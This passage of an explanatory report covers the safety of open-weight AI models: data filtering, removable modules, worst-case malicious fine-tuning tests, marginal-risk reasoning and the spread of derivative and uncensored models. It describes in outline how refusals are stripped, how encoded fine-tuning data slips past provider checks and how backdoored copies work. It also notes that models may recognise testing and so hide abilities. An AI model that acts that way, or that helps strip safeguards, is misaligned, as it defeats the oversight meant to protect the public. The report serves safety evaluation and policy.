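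Size could also matter, since larger models may learn a fact from fewer examples, but nobody has settled this. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Outsiders have little information with which to separate these explanations. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

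### Finer filters and active suppression

Research in 2026 has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Most of these experiments use models too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers use an ordinary subject as a stand-in.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. They hid individual words and phrases, so that a news story with one medical paragraph could stay in the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Discarding whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing.

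The finer filter's effect also lasted longer. A model trained on data filtered this way needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to regain the lost capability as a model treated with RMU, while a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many. That 1.5-fold margin is far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so filtering alone does not guarantee a large gain in durability.

Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a filtered model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject it doesn't recognise. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model filtered by word refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and didn't refuse noticeably more of the others. The model filtered by document refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters carefully can therefore use refusal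 training as well.

Developers can also use the discarded documents to make the model worse at the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar by training models on false statements about biology. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler method. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered text, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents.

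They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, roughly 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters the advantage was only threefold, so the method seems to work better in larger models. General performance declined only slightly.

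Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well beyond that point, the model scored about the same on medical questions as a model filtered word by word. Suppression appears to delay recovery more than prevent it.

The evidence is mixed on whether protection works better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a stronger effect in larger models before any tampering, as did Maiwald and colleagues. But in the *DETER* experiments, larger models protected by filtering alone were no harder to restore by fine-tuning than smaller ones, whereas the protein models did become harder to restore with size. All of these models are much smaller than the leading downloadable ones.

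### Parts that a developer can withhold

Filtering denies the knowledge to everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer can instead train the model on the sensitive material but confine what it learns to one part of the network, which can be removed before release. The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who controlled which parts of a network each kind of training data could change.

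Shilov and colleagues refined the method in their Wikipedia experiment. After they deleted the part of the network that held biology knowledge, restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as with their stricter filter. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Its main advantage is greater tolerance of labelling mistakes, because once part of the network has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject tend to change the same part.

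In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced versions of the model that performed about as well as five separately filtered models. When half of the training data had no labels, removing the modules limited the model's knowledge of the unwanted subjects more than filtering did. The filtered models knew those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with its modules removed.

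The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the researchers' fine-tuning test used only about half a million tokens, which they describe as the budget of a limited adversary, and they expect that a better-equipped adversary could recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

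Both methods require a developer to train a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to every layer, moved hazardous knowledge into them through further training, deleted those experts, and used a light version of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remained.

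The table shows scores on multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity, where random guessing would score 25%. The last two columns give scores after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with no life-science material.

| Model and subject | Original | After removal | Stripped model, after ordinary fine-tuning | RMU alone, after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
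| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result for Qwen3.5, whose biology score rose from 32.4% to only 42.8% when the developer fine-tuned the model with the extra experts still in place and deleted them afterwards. This result is useful to a developer preparing a release, but people who download the model have only the stripped version. When the researchers fine-tuned that version directly, the score rose to 63.0%.

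Deleting the experts without the unlearning clean-up left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%. The stripped models later returned to almost exactly these levels, which suggests that the deletion lasted and the unlearning wore off, although Gemma 4 did not follow the same pattern. This recovery came from training on ordinary data, so a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge would probably recover more of it.

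A developer can host the complete model on its own servers for approved users. The withheld experts need the same protection as any secret weights, because putting them back into the stripped Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge behind biological weapons fits this description. A model can write letters, summarise contracts and fix software without knowing which mutations help a virus spread through the air. Filtering seems much less effective against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than models that had seen it.

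Hacking is a different problem because much of the skill is ordinary programming. To attack a program, someone reads its code, works out how it handles unexpected input, and writes code that exploits a mistake. Programmers do the first two when they look for bugs, and security teams do all three to test their own systems. A filter could remove attack manuals and malicious software, but a model that had learned from millions of ordinary programs might still find the same flaws. Removing those programs too would ruin the model as a coding assistant, one of the main things people want it to be. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

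The cybersecurity questions in the table above test what a model knows about security. A model can lose that knowledge and still be able to break into a system, so those results don't show that the separation is possible. The researchers checked for side effects with tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and following instructions, none of which involves writing software. Gemma 4's mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after the removal, though later fine-tuning reversed most of the drop. The results leave open whether the stripped models could still find a flaw in a program or write good software.

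## How is the risk of a downloadable model tested before release?

A company that hosts a model can test the product its customers will use, with refusals, classifiers and monitoring switched on. A developer that publishes weights has to consider the most dangerous version that a capable person could make from them. OpenAI tried to build such a version of gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines tested versions of its Inkling models without refusals in 2026. Both companies then published the weights, partly because people could already download models of similar ability.

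### Testing the modified model

The usual safety test puts harmful requests to a finished model and counts how often it refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, points out that developers of earlier open-weight models relied on such tests, which cover only the version the developer ships. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may contain no dangerous knowledge, or it may contain expert knowledge that a little further training would expose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model further so that it can do more harm.

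Even these tests cannot establish the worst case. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from the weights, but that holds only if real attackers are no more capable than the testers. They also report that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could hide some abilities.

### How much refusals can hide

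The research group FAR.AI has built software to measure a model's safety gap, which is the difference in its effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines effective dangerous capability as a model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

Measuring it directly would take realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

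Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that *Deep Ignorance* also used. These questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers.

Suppose a large model has an accuracy of 70% and complies with 5% of dangerous requests (these figures are invented). Its effective dangerous capability is the product of the two, 0.035. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, that capability rises to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. For a small model with an accuracy of 40% and the same compliance rates, it rises from 0.02 to 0.38, a gap of 0.36. The large model has the wider gap because it has more knowledge, even though both models refuse at the same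 rate.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion), and the gap was wider in larger models. In one experiment, fine-tuning on only 51 harmful requests with answers removed the safeguards. A good refusal score is therefore least reassuring for the largest models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train.

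The measure works better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. A model that knew nothing and never refused would still score about 0.25, because guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right. The two factors also come from different sets of questions, and a model that picks the right option on a harmless question may still give useless instructions on a dangerous one.

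### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took the larger gpt-oss model, removed its refusals, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third area covered by OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. They thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

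They checked whether the modified model reached the framework's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They also compared it with four existing models. Three were downloadable: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The fourth was o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High.

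Removing the refusals was easy. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Its biology scores also rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable.

| Biology test | What it covers | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Too close to separate from all three |
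| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an unpublished procedure failed | Worse | Clearly better |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

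Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The modified model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, where an attack requires several linked steps, every model scored 0% without hints. The models mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing their time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

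Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone with a private copy could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. It reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach High in either area.

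Two choices in the study affect the comparison in opposite directions. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might trick the hosted model into providing. Real attackers would have had to get past o3's safeguards, so this probably overstated what they could already get and made gpt-oss look less significant. But the researchers did not fine-tune the other downloadable models or give them the same tools, which understated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more significant. Nobody knows whether these effects cancel out.

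Wallace and colleagues may also have underestimated the worst case. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model further. The cybersecurity results also became outdated quickly. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. A failure by gpt-oss in 2025 is weak evidence of what a later downloadable model could do.

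### What the outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight.

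METR considered six of the recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important to METR. The judgement that a model close to o3 was below High may therefore have depended heavily on one test and on thresholds that outsiders could not see.

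OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than those in the study. METR gives the example of a biology company that, without intending any harm, could retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the new weights, which other people could then develop further.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines explained how it had tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models it had recently released for download. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add significant risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because the models could handle images and audio or were easy to adapt. OpenAI's study had compared models by test scores alone and listed this as a limitation.

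The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with similar but harmless ones. Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of these organisations found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also says that those testing safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than the safeguards of such models.

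The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' tests covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, but its account of them is harder to check because it gives no scores and doesn't name the comparison models. The modified versions were also a less demanding test. Thinking Machines says it trained them to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at biology and hacking. The results are therefore good evidence that the model had no unusual abilities masked by its refusals, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded team could add.

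### Marginal risk, step by step

Both decisions relied on marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. As a formula:

Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

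The result can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a broad consensus by January 2025 that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. To see what each step requires, suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help criminals trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords.

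1. **Specify the threat.** The developer describes the attackers, their skills and resources, and how they would use the model. Here, a small gang would use it to write convincing personal emails.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** It finds out how often such attacks succeed when the gang has only templates, web search and hosted models.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Spam filters, staff training and a second login step may stop most attacks, however well someone writes the email.
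4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The developer tests whether the new model helps the gang fool more people, or only saves it some typing.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** If the second login step still works, hospitals can deal with better emails. If the model also helps attackers get around that step, they may need new defences.
6. **State the uncertainty and assumptions.** The result may depend on hospitals having installed the second login step, which not all of them have done.

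Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They think this explains part of the disagreement over open models. One researcher may show that a model can write a scam email while another shows that filters catch it, and both can be right. The survey dates from February 2024, so its findings on particular hazards are old, but its steps for assessing marginal risk do not depend on how capable the models are.

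The gpt-oss study concentrates on the fourth step and covers defences in much less detail. It also compares models with each other, whereas the framework is about what people can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Researchers could give one group of volunteers a web browser and another group a browser and the model, then compare how well they do on a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to cause harm. Such experiments take longer than running a benchmark, but they could show whether a five-point difference in benchmark scores affects what people can do.

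### Objections to using marginal risk

Some critics object that the standard of comparison changes with every release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss a "moving target", tied to the company's internal frameworks and made without outside oversight. Once a more capable model is available for download, it becomes part of the baseline for the next decision, so a release that would have looked alarming a year earlier can look ordinary. The baseline set by the most capable hosted models also moves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

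Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that if attackers can already download an equivalent model, withholding another protects very few people and denies its benefits to everyone else. This is a good argument about an individual release, but it doesn't show that the existing level of risk is acceptable, and it doesn't help a developer whose model would be the first to offer a dangerous ability.

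Small increases can also add up. Suppose every developer releases a model only if it raises total risk by no more than 5%. Twelve releases that each raise risk by 3% would all pass, but together they would raise it by about 43% (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43). This assumes nothing else changes. Better defences could offset the increase, and near-identical models may add much less than 3% each.

Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of modest releases does not gradually make highly dangerous abilities available to everyone. OpenAI meant its High threshold to serve that purpose for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also review the cumulative trend periodically. Developers could also compare each new model with both the latest models and those available on a fixed date, which would make gradual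 increases visible.

The objection that developers assess their own models is harder to answer. They choose the tests, the comparison models and the threshold, and they may have commercial reasons to release the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, though little about the programme is public.

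Hosted providers also make many of their own release decisions, but open weights let outsiders repeat a developer's tests after release and find mistakes that the company missed or chose not to mention. These findings come too late to improve any decision but the next one. Reviews before release are more useful, and both OpenAI and Thinking Machines arranged some. Such reviews are limited when, as with METR's, the developer sets the scope, keeps its threshold private and has to approve what the reviewers publish.

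### Matching the tests to the release

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and overlook the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and compare them with what developers did for 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

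Tse and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should depend on how a downloadable model compares with the best closed models. A model that would exceed them should get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit. One that matches them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simpler check. This would spare small developers the cost of an OpenAI-style study, which few of them could afford. Someone would also have to measure a model's abilities before deciding how much testing it needs, and the safety gap results suggest that this measurement should not depend on the model's willingness to answer.

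They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to the training data, the training method, the tools a model can use or how people will access it. A developer that has tested a model for hosting would therefore have to test it again before publishing the weights, even if the weights had not changed.

### Should downloadable models face a lower threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a release. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Once the weights are public, more people can modify the model and use it in more settings, and nobody can monitor all of them or revoke their access.

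How much lower the threshold for open release should be depends on how well hosted safeguards work. As a simplified example, suppose models' abilities are rated on a numbered scale, and the expected harm from an unguarded model doubles with each level. If a provider's safeguards prevent three-quarters of that harm, a hosted model at level 6 carries the same residual risk as an unguarded downloadable model at level 4, so the threshold for open release should be two levels lower. If the safeguards prevent half the harm, the difference is one level, and if they prevent none, the thresholds should be the same. A company that wants a much lower threshold for open models is therefore implying that hosted safeguards prevent much of the harm.

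Developers also need to specify which version of the model the threshold applies to. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, but they define the lower threshold by the model's abilities as released. If a developer has already measured a maliciously fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did, lowering the threshold to account for fine-tuning would count the same danger twice. Unmonitored use and the permanence of the release would still be reasons to lower it.

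The framework also considers how well society can absorb harm. The same model could be too dangerous to release while hospitals run outdated software, but acceptable once they have fixed it. Open models can help fix such software, and Tse and colleagues accept that thresholds could rise as communities find threats and build defences. A developer that relies on this argument would need evidence that the defences are already in place, because attackers can use a model the day it is released, while a hospital may take months to update its systems.

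No government or standards body has yet turned these ideas into a common limit. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) adds that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for doing so. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and would consider limiting some weights to verified users in high-stakes fields. Until such standards exist, each developer decides for itself how to respond to a worrying test result.

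## Which hazards depend on how a model is deployed, and how do they spread?

Before release, developers test mainly for deliberate misuse, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Publishing the weights also changes hazards that involve no bad intent. It makes some worse, such as safeguards weakening when someone retrains the model, and reduces others, such as losing a service when the provider shuts it down. Hosted and downloadable models also differ in how quickly a fault spreads and how long it lasts.

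### Seven hazards compared

The table compares a hosted model with a copy people run themselves. The last column gives a reason the difference may be smaller than it looks.

| Hazard | Worse when the model is | Why | What narrows the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Downloadable | Users can remove refusals, and nobody monitors them | The largest models need costly hardware and skill |
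| Safeguards weakened by ordinary fine-tuning | Downloadable | Anyone can retrain the model, and nobody has to retest it | Some hosted services also sell fine-tuning |
| Inherited flaws | Downloadable, once a repair exists | Each operator has to install the repair | A flaw in a hosted model reaches every customer at once |
| Tampered or fake copies | Downloadable | Strangers can publish altered files under a familiar name | Careful users can check who published a file |
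| Unmarked synthetic content | Downloadable | The user controls the software that adds the marks | People can strip marks from hosted output too |
| Exposure of private data | Hosted | Requests leave the user's premises | Personal data learned in training stays in every downloaded copy |
| Outage or loss of access | Hosted | One company can cut off all its customers | Privately owned hardware also fails |

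Tse and colleagues expect deliberate misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Attackers do not need an advanced model to spread malware through a fake copy of one. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported that someone had imitated the Hugging Face page of Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to spread software that steals information from Windows computers. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and drew 244,000 downloads, although not every download necessarily infected a computer. Safety tests of the real model could not have prevented the harm, because it came from ordinary malware.

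A tampered model can be harder to spot, because it may work normally until a certain phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which gives a single person more chances to insert a backdoor. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which backdoors still worked after other people had adapted the model. A hosted provider could also serve a compromised model, but its customers would know which company to hold responsible.

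Downloading reduces the last two hazards in the table because the user no longer depends on the provider. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of governments, which can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks with no outside connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. Hugging Face (2026), which has a commercial interest in open models, says that running them on domestic hardware makes a country less reliant on foreign-controlled cloud services. Because of this independence, OpenAI also could not stop a government from using the models in a way that OpenAI considered dangerous.

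### Safeguards lost by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) both credit that study and list several later ones with similar results, some of which used standard datasets of instructions and answers.

Training a model on a harmless task, such as summarising contracts, can make it more willing to explain how to build a weapon. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes several possible explanations. Refusal training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how answers begin could undo it. Refusal may also depend on a small share of the weights, which new training can overwrite. Finally, models may revert towards what they learned in pretraining, because that stage involved so much more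 data.

Some harmless data weakens a model's safeguards more than other harmless data does. *Safety Offset Learning* describes an experiment in which He and colleagues picked out ordinary examples that resembled harmful ones, either in how the model represented them internally or in how they would change its weights. Fine-tuning on those examples weakened the safeguards. A hospital that read through such a dataset before using it would probably see nothing wrong.

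Hosted models can also stop refusing harmful requests after customers fine-tune them through an API. Some attackers encode the harmful requests and answers in their training data so that each example appears harmless when the provider checks it. The provider can still test the fine-tuned model before running it.

Testing a retrained downloadable model is up to whoever retrained it. *SafeTune* (2026) introduces software intended to help these people measure and repair the damage that retraining does to a model's safety. Its developers have not established whether the repairs last through further fine-tuning, or whether their advice works on a model that someone else retrained without keeping records. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes another approach, which limits how much retraining changes the weights that safety depends on. Both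 approaches help only operators who know about the problem. People who download a retrained model cannot assume that the original developer's refusal scores still apply to it.

### How faults and repairs spread

When a provider finishes rolling out an update to a hosted model, every customer receives it, whether it introduces a fault or repairs one. OpenAI took two days to roll out a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and about one day to reverse it.

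People retrain a downloadable model, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or build it into an agent, which is a program that carries out tasks using tools. They then publish the results, and other people modify those. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, counted more than 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of these are derivatives. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found just over a million links between a model and one derived from it in a snapshot from October 2025.

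Models derived from a downloadable model usually inherit its flaws because they start from its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these flaws can include vulnerability to attacks and an ability to get around monitoring. If the developer publishes corrected weights, somebody still has to rebuild each derivative, because it is a separate file based on the old weights.

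An example with invented figures shows how long this can take. Suppose a developer publishes a repaired model, and each month 20% of the operators still running the faulty version switch. The share still exposed after *n* months is:

Share exposed = 0.8ⁿ

After six months that is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The average operator takes five months to switch.

Operators of a derivative model have to wait for its maker to rebuild it from the repaired weights. If each maker has a 20% chance of doing so in any month, and operators start switching the month after the rebuild, far more of them are still exposed at six months than if they didn't have to wait.

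| What the operator runs | Updates needed | Still exposed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 1 | 26% |
| A derivative | 2 | 66% |
| A derivative of a derivative | 3 | 90% |

The case in the last row probably affects few people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of Hugging Face, found that only 7% of model downloads went to models two or more derivations away from the original. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and compressed copies for 4%, so derivatives one step from the original are common.

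The calculation also assumes that every operator wants the repair. Suppose the fault is that the model helps with fraud, and 10% of the original model's operators keep it for that reason. After six months, about 34% of operators still run the faulty model, and three in ten of those want the fault. After two years, just over 10% still run it, and almost all of them want the fault. The developer could truthfully say that nearly nine in ten operators had updated, even though the repair had done little to reduce the fraud.

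Slow updating also limits the damage from a bad update. If OpenAI had offered the sycophantic GPT-4o as a download and operators had switched at the same 20% a month, only about 3% of them would have installed it in the first four days. But OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem, because it could not have monitored how operators used the model. In a family tree of models, mistakes in new versions are therefore easier to contain than flaws in the original.

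### Abilities travel with the weights, but restrictions don't

Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as surveillance or medical decisions. Derivatives keep the original model's abilities, but the restrictions are in licences and documents that somebody has to copy to each new derivative.

Xu and colleagues tracked whether use restrictions stayed publicly visible as models were adapted, following 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models on Hugging Face over as many as ten generations. The share that still publicly showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. After one generation, public documents were clear enough for an outsider to audit the restrictions on 38% of models. That share rose above half in some of the next few generations, then dropped to 9% after seven.

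Merging models may slightly increase the loss of licence restrictions. Merging a restricted model with an unrestricted one produced a permissively licensed model 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models were restricted. Xu and colleagues found no comparable loss among Python software packages, which declare their licence terms in machine-readable form.

Other studies also found that many licences were lost after a single step. Han and colleagues examined 908,449 models and found no licence on 57% of those made with adapters, which are small files of extra weights that people add to a model. About 8% of fine-tuned models had different licence terms from the model they came from. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that applications built on a model with an AI-specific licence kept that licence only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications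 that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's AI licence. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and these may not be typical.

Many popular models have no use restrictions that could be lost. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences. When a restriction is lost, it matters most for companies that would have obeyed it, such as one that uses a model for medical decisions without knowing that the original developer had forbidden this.

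### How one skilled person can supply many others

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, ranging from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the connections between the groups matter more than any single group, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users.

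*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the best count of models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. It found 3,471 among models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 for each original. Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so these copies are the ones most people can use.

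Most people who remove a model's safeguards leave the repackaging to others. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that removed safeguards and at least 1,011 that repackaged the resulting models, and only 24% of the first group did both. Removing refusals has also become easier. It used to take a working knowledge of a model's internals, but a tool released in late 2025 reduced it to a single command. After that, the number of new modified models, not counting repackaged copies, rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

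Other people build these models into software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one, and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In 110 cases the software mentioned a connection to the messaging app Telegram, through which people can use a model by chatting with it. Those people are using a hosted service whose operator has chosen a model without safeguards.

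These figures measure the supply of modified models, not the harm they cause. The models and copies make up only about 0.4% of what Hugging Face hosts, and 41% of the modified models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading downloadable models have. Removing refusals exposes more dangerous knowledge in larger models, so a count that treats every model alike is a poor measure of the total risk. The count could also be too low, because the researchers searched mainly by keyword and would have missed many models whose publishers did not advertise the change.

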